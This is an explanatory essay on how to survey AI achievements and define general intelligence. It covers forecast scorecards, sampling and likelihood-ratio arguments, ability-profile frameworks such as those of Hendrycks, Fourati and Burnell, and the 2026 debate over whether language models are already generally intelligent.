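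Stanford HAI's AI Index is much broader. The 2026 edition has nine chapters, including separate chapters on science and medicine for the first time, and it reports failures alongside successes. Robots succeeded 89.4% of the time on a simulated handling test but in only 12% of household tasks. Leading models beat human chemists on average on one benchmark but scored below 20% at replicating work in astrophysics. However, the Index can include only what somebody has measured. It cites a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI, in which nearly half relied on exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data. Published studies therefore provide much more evidence about how medical AI performs on exam questions than about how it performs with patients.

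In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, tried a design that makes such gaps visible. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, by Eckersley and Nasser, sorted the field into problems, ways of measuring progress on each problem, and individual scores. A problem could be listed without a measure, which showed that nobody had yet worked out how to test it. But EFF took its data from blog posts, specialist websites, review articles and research papers, so the list had the most entries in areas where researchers were already active. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, had more than 50 scores. The list also took a lot of work to maintain, and it has not been updated since 2017, according to a notice on EFF's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research (Archived)* (2017).

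Katja Grace and her co-authors instead fixed a list of milestones in advance and asked AI researchers when each would become feasible. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports answers from 352 researchers on 32 milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers on 39 tasks. The 2023 survey included all the earlier milestones, even any that Grace and her colleagues thought AI had already reached.

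Fixing the list of tasks beforehand stops a surveyor from quietly dropping those that AI still cannot do. But it does not make the list representative, since the first version grew out of interviews with machine-learning researchers. Eight of the 39 tasks involve games and none involves proteins, medicine or weather, so AlphaFold would not count as an achievement.

### Which milestones has AI reached?

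Levermore (2023) checked the 2016 survey's forecasts as of March 2023. By his count, the researchers had expected AI to reach nine milestones by then, and it had reached ten. Their Brier score was 0.21, where lower is better and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. They were about right on the total but only somewhat better than that baseline at predicting which milestones AI would reach. Levermore warns that some of his judgments were subjective and that he could count only what laboratories had made public.

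GPT-4 came out two weeks later, and chatbots were soon writing passable school essays, which researchers in 2016 had expected by 2026. The larger surprises came from the tasks that had seemed furthest away. In 2023 the researchers expected six of the 39 tasks to take more than ten years.

| Task, without further human input | Expected by about | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a famous open mathematics problem from a list | 2050 | Reached in September 2026 |
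| Routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2045 | Proofs yes, but people chose most of the problems |
| Carry out and write up a publishable machine-learning study | 2042 | Not shown; models still make serious mistakes in planning experiments |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | Not reached |
| Replicate a published machine-learning study | 2035 | Unclear |
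| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 2035 | Partly; models have worked out the rules of small grid games |

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result fits the first task closely, since the agents started from the list of Millennium Prize Problems and solved one. The Riemann proof fits less well because Levent Alpöge guided the work. So within three years, AI had completed the task that the researchers placed last of all 39. It still cannot wire a house, which they had expected a decade before that task.

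### Forecasts scored against events

Forecasters often underestimated AI progress well beyond mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The table shows some of these forecasts. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of programming contest problems.

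| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
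| Solving a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, and the general public did worst. AI researchers did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

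Some of these misses reflect bad timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how its panel arrived at the three-hour figure. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, but METR added results for a stronger Anthropic model before the survey closed, so the forecasts were out of date almost immediately.

The mathematics forecast is harder to excuse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about the field. If so, even a group that leaned optimistic predicted a date nearly 30 years too late.

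Other scorecards look much worse for AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. By September, it had settled five, and only the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad was right. The misses included claims that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* scores 18 predictions about health, poverty and government from a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Their average is 18 out of 100, but this doesn't mean they were wrong, because the essay's dates for health, for instance, start only once "powerful AI" exists.

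These scorecards do not contradict Todd, because he mostly used forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue, both of which have risen fast. Bold statements by famous people attract attention partly because they are extreme, so a list of them will contain many misses. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth so far.

### Choices that change the result

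A sampling frame is the full list of fields or tasks from which a survey draws, including those where AI has failed or nobody has tried it. Lists of announced results have no sampling frame, but counts of the most-cited open problems in mathematics do. A survey across fields could use a national classification of occupations or a university's list of departments as its frame. Nobody compiled either with AI in mind, so neither is biased towards fields where AI does well.

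The surveyor also has to decide what counts as one achievement. A list that counted each of OpenAI's 372 mathematical results from October separately, plus one result from each of seven other fields, would be 98% mathematics. Expert forecasts also depend on the unit. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about every *occupation*. Grace and colleagues call this surprising, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks.

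The AI Impacts list and the expert surveys also set different thresholds for success. Both are reasonable, but they suit different questions. AI Impacts lists AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of StarCraft players in 2019. The surveys' StarCraft milestone is stricter, because the program must beat the very best players half the time using only video of the screen. AI Impacts also lists AlphaZero for its play at Go, while the surveys' Go milestone requires a program to beat the best players after no more practice games than they have had. The surveys give estimates of about 50,000 games for Lee Sedol and a hundred million for AlphaGo.

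Grace's surveys count a task as feasible if a well-funded laboratory could build a system for it within a year, even if no one has done so. Respondents to the survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) instead gave dates by which someone would have achieved each milestone and made it public. That standard is easier to check, but it misses feasible tasks that no laboratory has tried.

News reports often mix different thresholds for what counts as an achievement without saying so. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results from ten days in November. It puts a computer-checked Riemann proof beside a "candidate framework" for quantum gravity and a "proposed" definition of the Standard Model of particle physics. A survey should not give a proposal the same credit as a proof. The annual State of AI Report sensibly counts a prediction with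 several parts as right only if every part comes true. According to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), the report applied this rule to its own last ten predictions and scored two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

When a survey combines its results into a total, the total depends on how much weight each field gets. Suppose AI succeeds in eight fields out of ten, and the two failures are kinds of physical work that together employ half of all workers. The score is 80% if every field counts equally and 50% if each field counts in proportion to its employment.

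A survey of AI achievements needs to distinguish at least three kinds of missing result: AI tried and failed, nobody has tried, and someone tried but did not publish. Researchers within a single science often leave failures unpublished, so a survey across sciences misses those failures too. It also leaves out whole fields where nothing happened.

### Seven results, counted several ways

A short list of famous results could include AlphaFold's protein structures, WeatherNext's forecasts, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the attack on the HAWK signature scheme, the score of 49 out of 50 on TheoPhysEval, and the old ciphers that people deciphered with AI in autumn 2026.

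| What the surveyor counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Results | 7 |
| Fields (proteins, weather, mathematics, cryptography, physics, historical ciphers) | 6 |
| Companies behind the systems | 3 |
| Results from specialised systems | 2, both from Google DeepMind |
| Results from general-purpose models | 5, from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Most fields in which a single named model succeeded | 2, GPT-6 Astra in physics and ciphers |

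The list shows that AI has succeeded in six fields and that one model has succeeded in two. The first count is relevant to whether neural networks are a general method. The second is closer to what people usually mean by a general system, but it is surely too low, because the list leaves out writing software and answering science questions, which GPT-6 Astra and its rivals also do.

The seven also differ in how much they show about failure. AlphaFold's score covers every target in a contest, WeatherNext's covers whole seasons of storms, and TheoPhysEval's covers a fixed set of questions. The ciphers came from an existing list. The HAWK attack and the two mathematical results are single successes, which don't show how many similar attempts failed.

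The list also includes no outright failures. In the same period, language models still read clocks much worse than people did, and neural networks built to predict gene activity were less accurate than simple addition. Someone who started a survey from famous results would have had no reason to look for either failure.

### How much do eight successes out of ten prove?

A calculation with invented numbers makes the effect of these choices clearer. Suppose a surveyor compares Epoch AI's two explanations, "deep" (one broad ability) and "contingent" (separate efforts for each field). AI succeeds in any given field with probability 0.8 under broad ability and 0.4 under separate efforts. The surveyor looks at ten independent fields and finds eight successes and two failures. The likelihood ratio measures how much better one explanation predicts this result than the other:

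(0.8⁸ × 0.2²) / (0.4⁸ × 0.6²) = 2⁸ / 3² ≈ 28

Each success is twice as likely under broad ability as under separate efforts, and each failure is three times as likely under separate efforts. Together, the successes and failures favour broad ability by about 28 to 1. Someone who started with even odds should be about 97% confident in broad ability, and someone who started at 10 to 1 against it should think it nearly three times as likely as separate efforts.

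Now suppose the surveyor missed some failures because nobody had published them.

| Fields actually tried | Successes | Failures | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | Broad ability, 28 to 1 |
| 13 | 8 | 5 | Neither |
| 15 | 8 | 7 | Separate efforts, 9 to 1 |
| 20 | 8 | 12 | Separate efforts, about 2,000 to 1 |

Three failures missing from the survey are enough to cancel the evidence. If the surveyor collects successes until there are eight and records no failures, the list doesn't favor either explanation, because anyone with enough fields to search could compile it whichever explanation was true.

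Dependence between fields also shrinks the ratio. If the ten fields form five pairs that always succeed or fail together, they count as only four successes and one failure, and the ratio is 2⁴/3, or about 5 to 1. If all eight successes have a single cause and both failures have another, the ratio falls to 2/3, which slightly favours separate efforts.

A broad ability would make many fields improve together, so a survey should count results in different fields as one only if they share a narrower cause, such as the same training data or the same skill. Mathematics, cryptography and theoretical physics all require mathematical reasoning, so success in all three may be closer to one success than to three.

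The ratio depends just as much on the assumed probabilities. Developers with billions of dollars to spend might succeed in most fields even if each needed separate work. If the probability of success with separate efforts is 0.7 instead of 0.4, the original eight successes and two failures favour broad ability by only 1.3 to 1. Even a perfect survey of ten fields would then provide little evidence for choosing between the explanations, and experiments on transfer would be a better use of time.

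The seven famous results give a much lower ratio than 28, even with the original probabilities. AlphaFold and WeatherNext don't count, because building a separate system for each problem is what "separate efforts" means. If mathematics, cryptography and physics count as one success and the ciphers as another, the ratio is 2², or 4 to 1. Adding clock reading as a failure lowers it to 4 to 3. Counting the mathematical fields separately would raise the ratio, and looking for more failures would lower it.

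### A procedure for a careful survey

A survey could avoid most of these problems by settling the choices before anyone looks at the results.

1. Decide which meaning of "general" is at issue. To learn whether one system can do many tasks, pick a single trained model and follow it through every field.
2. Take the list of fields from a source that has nothing to do with AI, and draw from it by lottery. Twenty fields is a bare minimum. If AI succeeds in 14 of them, the usual 95% margin of error on that 70% is still about 20 percentage points either way.
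3. For each field, write down a typical task, the human or rival baseline, the threshold for success and a closing date. Ask someone who works in the field whether the task matters there.
4. Run the test directly where possible, since published results leave out failures. Otherwise search as hard for failures as for successes, and label fields where nobody has tried.
5. For each success, record which system did the work, how much people helped, who marked the result and whether the answers could have been in the training data.
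6. Merge results that share a narrow cause. Then report separate totals for results, fields and models, and show how much the conclusion changes under different weights and thresholds.
7. Repeat the survey every year with the same fields and thresholds. Put any new fields in a separate list, so that a rise in the score cannot come from adding fields where AI already does well.

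## General intelligence: definitions, ability profiles and the argument from breadth

Counting an AI system's successes cannot settle whether it is generally intelligent, because people disagree about what general intelligence is. A machine that has it is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and could be used almost anywhere human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 for the title of a book. The book's definition put more weight on learning to solve unfamiliar problems. A machine trained in advance for every existing job would come close to meeting Gubrud's definition, but it would not meet the book's if it could not learn a new job.

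### Levels of generality

In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. They rate how well a system performs compared with skilled adults. They also ask whether it reaches that standard on one kind of task or on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Specialised examples | General examples in 2023 |
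|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | About the level of an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and similar chatbots |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Voice assistants | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Image generators | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None |

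This works well for specialised systems, which do only one kind of task. A general-purpose model may do research mathematics but read clocks worse than most people, so its level depends on which tasks make up the "wide range".

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) treat generality as one of four properties of an AI agent, along with autonomy, power to affect its surroundings and complexity of goals. They rate each property on its own scale. A driverless taxi rates high for autonomy and low for generality, while an ordinary chatbot is the other way round.

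### GPT-5's ability profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its range of tasks from psychology. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human test scores, and which most modern intelligence tests draw on. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. The questions are often simple. For example, one general-knowledge question is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread.

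| Ability | Part of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning, working out hidden rules | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping track of a long video | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new facts and experiences | 0 | 0 |
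| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is wrong in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, comparing | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it does not gain lasting knowledge from its conversations the way a person usually does from a week in a new job.

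The total of 57% lets full marks in mathematics make up for having no long-term memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this, because human abilities depend on one another and a complete failure in one may cripple the rest. He uses a family of averages in which a number *p* controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the scores as fractions of full marks, then:

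*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which is zero if any score is zero. GPT-5's geometric mean is therefore zero. Fourati's table gives 16% only because he replaces zeros with one millionth to keep the formulas defined. Replacing them with one thousandth would give about 31%, and with one billionth about 8%, so the 16% doesn't measure GPT-5's ability.

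His preferred measure is more robust. It averages *M*ₚ over every value of *p* from −1 to 1:

score = ½ ∫ *M*ₚ d*p*

On this measure GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. Counting GPT-5's zero as exactly zero would lower its score only to about 22%.

The measure still depends heavily on one ability, storing memories. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 3 out of 10 for this ability and is otherwise the same. Its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, while by a rough calculation Fourati's score would rise from 24% to about 54%. So most of the gap between 57% and 24% comes from this one missing ability. Whether memory storage deserves that much weight depends on the work. An employee with no memory of last week would be nearly useless, but a mathematician who could finish a proof in one sitting might manage without it.

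Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic than 57% because it is closer to GPT-5's scores of 10–18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This is weak support because percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable. The best score on those puzzles has since reached 91%.

The profile of GPT-5 is also more than a year old. Newer models would probably do better on reasoning and working memory, since GPT-6 Astra can learn unfamiliar games and find a passage in a text as long as several books. They would still lose marks on vision, because even Astra gets nearly half of the questions about everyday scenes wrong. Their score for storing memories is hard to guess, because a model could perhaps use saved notes to do some of the tasks, such as remembering a user's corrections and applying them unprompted.

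### Ten faculties and a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues' framework, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, also has ten parts, but it compares an AI system's performance on each with that of actual people. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking, for instance noticing that an answer is a guess. The other two parts, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the building blocks.

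In this procedure, researchers first test the system on a wide range of private tasks for each faculty, and an outside body checks the tasks and the results. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty. They do not average the scores across faculties, so the dispute about how to combine them does not arise.

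Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses and is likely to struggle with some real-world work. By that standard most people have significant weaknesses too. If the ten faculties were unrelated, the chance that a person would be above the median on all of them would be:

(½)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

Human abilities are correlated to some extent. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores were normally distributed, about 1 person in 11 would reach the median on every ability. Reaching the median on all of them is therefore much harder than matching a typical person, who falls below it on at least one.

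Many of the tests the framework needs did not exist when it came out. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the areas where they saw the largest gaps. Burnell and colleagues would test a model together with its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They admit that this is a little like calling someone more intelligent for having a calculator.

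### The argument from breadth

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that these lists require too much, and they conclude that current language models are already generally intelligent. The four work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science, and published their essay, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, in *Nature* in February.

Informally, a system is often said to have general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. General intelligence needs breadth, meaning ability in several fields, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. It does not need perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either, and it does not need to work the way a human brain does.

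People infer one another's intelligence from conversation and problem solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and no single test is decisive. Chen and colleagues want to judge machines by the same standard. Johnson, writing for their university, describes the three tiers of evidence they use. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes Olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had met the first two tiers, and they wrote before AI's mathematical results of autumn 2026.

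The argument from breadth is an inference to the best explanation. Its premise is that general intelligence would explain such broad and deep performance better than anything else would, so the argument's strength depends on how well other explanations fit. Developers could also produce a broad model by training it separately for each field, and a reader cannot tell which explanation is right from a list of successes that leaves out the failures.

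Chen and colleagues rightly point out that we credit a person with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for language models. But we know a great deal about what else a person can do. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes that one skill often predicts similar skills in humans, but not in AI. An Olympiad medal is therefore weaker evidence about a model's other abilities than about a student's, and the model would need more tests to meet the same standard.

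### Does it matter how the answers come about?

In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that behaviour alone can never prove intelligence. In principle, a big enough look-up table could hold a suitable reply to everything anyone might type, and it would converse perfectly even though nobody would call it intelligent.

Such a table could not exist. With a keyboard of 30 characters and messages 100 characters long, it would need about 10¹⁴⁸ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin knows this and says his point is conceptual. He is right that correct outputs alone do not amount to intelligence. But Chen and colleagues only have to explain systems that exist, and stored answers cannot explain how a model learns the rules of an unfamiliar game.

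Maudlin's other, stronger objection is that a sensible person explaining behaviour uses everything they know, including how whatever produced it came to exist. So it is not prejudice to draw different conclusions from the same answer depending on whether it came from a person or from a program built by a large team of engineers.

Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, one of the replies Nature published, that the brain is a black box but language models are not. He says we attribute human behaviour to intelligence because we have no complete account of how the brain produces thought. In his view, the fact that engineers built language models to predict the next piece of text is enough to explain what they do.

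This seems too strong. Knowing that a model learned by predicting text does not explain why it can prove a theorem when an earlier model, trained in much the same way, could not. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but would require behaviour that a system's known mechanism cannot fully explain. No computer program could meet that condition, because its mechanism always explains what it does, and people would also fail to meet it if neuroscience were complete.

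*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, has more evidence behind it. They recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and then did the same with new photographs. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. They also describe a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but a test that scored only the ratings would not have shown that people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models gave confident answers.

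Such a difference could matter a great deal to a newspaper or a hospital, but it is still a difference in behaviour. A behavioural test that included doubtful cases and asked for a level of confidence would detect it. The study is therefore a good argument against relying on narrow tests, but it gives weaker support to the claim that behaviour can never be enough.

Some of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' other evidence is weaker now. They described AI's successes on open mathematical problems as mostly fast searching and recombining of existing techniques. That was reasonable when the best-known examples were Erdős problems, but the results of autumn 2026 are harder to dismiss that way. Their claim that models depend heavily on people to set tasks and correct mistakes has held up better. Epoch AI's staff tested the best models on their own jobs and would have rejected every piece of work or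 sent it back.

A related objection is that language models only interpolate, which means that they fill in gaps between examples they have seen. In the discussion on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one commenter says there are strong theoretical reasons to believe this, but adds that most human work, science included, is interpolation too. Another replies that the distinction hardly makes sense for systems with so many inputs. Suppose a network has seen 1,000 examples, each a list of 10,000 unrelated numbers. A new example has a 99.8% chance of falling within the range already seen on any one of those numbers. The chance that it does so on all 10,000 is:

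0.998¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 in a billion

In that sense, nearly every new input lies outside the training data. It is more useful to measure experimentally how much a task can differ from the training data before performance collapses.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the argument from breadth back to functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mind is what it does, not what it is made of. But a functionalist need not count a look-up table as a mind. Most functionalists care about how a system's parts work together as well as about its output, and looking up an answer is a very different process from reasoning to it.

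### Errors, bodies, goals and learning

Chen and colleagues answer several objections in advance, some better than others. They say that models' false statements, often called hallucinations, do not rule out intelligence, because people also have false memories and confidently state things that are wrong. This is a fair point, but critics object more to the kind of errors than to their number. A commenter on Daily Nous notes that a professor can usually say where their own knowledge ends, an ability Burnell and colleagues call metacognition.

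Chen and colleagues answer the objection that language models have no bodies by pointing to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They add that we would credit an alien with intelligence even if we knew it only by radio. The philosopher Daniel Story finds this inconsistent with their essay's definition of general intelligence, which is based on the cognitive tasks that humans do. Some of those tasks involve moving and handling things, and an alien on the radio could be intelligent without being able to do them. Chen and colleagues could repair the definition by limiting it to non-physical tasks, as Morris and Hendrycks do, but they would then be claiming less.

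A better reason to care about bodies may be that people never write down much of what they know. According to a commenter on Leiter Reports, law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The models learned from written judgments, which leave out some of the considerations that decide a case.

On goals, the essay says a system can be intelligent without ever starting anything itself, and compares language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thinks the essay asserts this without arguing for it. General intelligence could plausibly include forming new goals when circumstances change and adapting one's behaviour to pursue them. An oracle that answered every question correctly would be very useful, but its users would have to notice which questions needed asking,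 which in many jobs is harder than answering them.

Language models also need far more examples than a child does. Chen and colleagues reply that someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays just as well as someone who took one. The two do play chess equally well, but anyone guessing which would learn bridge faster would choose the one who took a year. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, so under his definition the difference in learning time is what matters.

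*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, criticizes the essay for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Quattrociocchi and colleagues similarly say that the essay redefines AGI, which in their account originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions. Early usage was less uniform than that, since Gubrud's definition and the book's already differed in emphasis. Still, Chen and colleagues chose a fairly undemanding meaning, and much of their conclusion follows from that choice.

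### Older doubts about adding up successes

Long before language models, critics doubted that a run of successes in AI was evidence of general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s on, objected when researchers called each new program a first step towards human intelligence. The phrase implies that more steps of the same kind will lead to the goal. Dreyfus compared this to climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the moon, because the climber gets closer with every branch but can't reach the moon that way.

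AlphaZero fits Dreyfus's comparison, because no amount of further chess training would have taught it to write a letter. Language models fit less well, because developers have taken them from predicting words to conversation, then to Olympiad problems and then to research mathematics, using much the same approach with larger networks and more training. Dreyfus gives a good reason not to assume that this progress will continue, but we can't tell from his analogy where any particular approach will stop.

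In his 1973 essay *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, worried that psychologists were studying one effect at a time and asking a yes-or-no question about each, such as whether people search their memory item by item or all at once. He doubted that any number of such answers would add up to a theory of the mind. Among other remedies, he suggested building a single program that could do many different tasks.

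AI researchers now have something like that program, but not the understanding that Newell hoped would come with it. They mostly study language models the way psychologists in 1973 studied people, one task at a time, with one benchmark for planning and another for reading clocks. A new score adds to a model's ability profile but doesn't explain why the model is better at some tasks than others.

Mitchell updated Dreyfus's objection in a 2021 paper on common mistakes in thinking about AI. The first mistake she listed was assuming that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She thought common sense had usually been the unexpected obstacle to getting from one to the other. In The Yale Review she gives a more recent example, in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on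 Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. Their size doesn't affect the answer, which is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, yet every model did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not make this mistake. Questions about everyday pictures suggest that some of the weakness remains.

### Measuring generality without "intelligence"

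Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the word "intelligence" from AI testing altogether. They find three assumptions behind most tests of it. Generality is the idea that a system should do well on many kinds of task. Stability is the idea that there is a fixed set of tasks worth testing. Realism is the idea that a single real property, intelligence, lies behind success on all of them. Dhar and colleagues think that only generality is worth keeping, and they define it as a model's average performance:

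*E*(*M*) = average of *f*_M(*t*) over tasks *t* drawn from *Q*

Here *f*_M(*t*) is how well model *M* does on task *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *Q* gives how common each task is. In the paper's example, three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains for all three sports and succeeds. The second prepares for a fixed list that leaves out polo, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single quality of "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands.

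Dhar and colleagues assume what their example is meant to show, because they state without argument that the first robot learns something that carries over to every sport and that no underlying athletic quality exists. Whether abilities share a common basis is a factual question, and the answer affects what a tester should expect. If they do, a good average on 50 tasks is a reason for optimism about the 51st; otherwise it is little evidence about tasks outside those 50.

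An average also depends on *Q*, and somebody has to choose it. Dhar and colleagues see another weakness themselves. Two models can have the same average although one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other fails on trivial ones. They therefore add a measure of how success varies with difficulty. If ψ(*h*) is the success rate on tasks of difficulty *h*, and *h̄* is the average difficulty of the tasks the model gets right, the spread *S* comes from:

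*S*² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² ψ(*h*) d*h*

They measure generality as 1/*S*, so a model counts as more general when *S* is smaller. The aim is sensible, because a model that solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing harder is easy to rely on. But the formula can rate a weaker model as more general. If one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and another solves every task up to difficulty 4, their values of *S* are about 0.29 and 2.31. The weaker model then counts as eight times as general, although the stronger one can do everything it can and more. A measure of how abruptly success falls off as difficulty rises would avoid this.

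Many discussions would still improve if people replaced the word with a specific claim, such as "This model scores above the median adult on 40 of these 50 tasks." A critic can check that claim without a theory of the mind.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

The argument moved from journals to the news on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". His other remarks were more cautious. According to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that its era had begun. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

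Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an October 2025 agreement under which Microsoft kept special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI announced AGI and a panel of experts verified the announcement. By September 2026, Brockman said, the term no longer had any contractual effect. Siegler concludes that "AGI" has become a marketing term.

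Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, had already suggested a position between the two camps. Willison (2025) quotes him describing OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 as "Jagged AGI". Mollick meant that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable that people often needed expertise to find out where to trust them. Both points still apply to the much stronger models of late 2026.

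Much of the disagreement is about definitions. The same models pass or fail depending on which one a person has in mind.

| Standard | Do the best models of late 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: broad and strong performance, with no need for perfection, a body or independent goals | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues' "competent" level: at least the median skilled adult on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks | Unclear, because it depends on the tasks |
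| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult's level in all ten abilities | Probably not, because of vision and perhaps memory |
| Burnell and colleagues: above the human median on all ten faculties | Doubtful, because of perception |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues: reliable in unfamiliar conditions without much human help | No |

Even if people agreed on a definition, they would still disagree about what to expect of the models. Gary Marcus, a co-author of both Hendrycks's definition and the reply in Nature, expects Astra to struggle with open-ended work despite its success at unfamiliar games. An optimist might expect its ability to learn those games to carry over to such work. An employer could test this by giving a model an unfamiliar job for six months, with duties that change and nobody checking each step.
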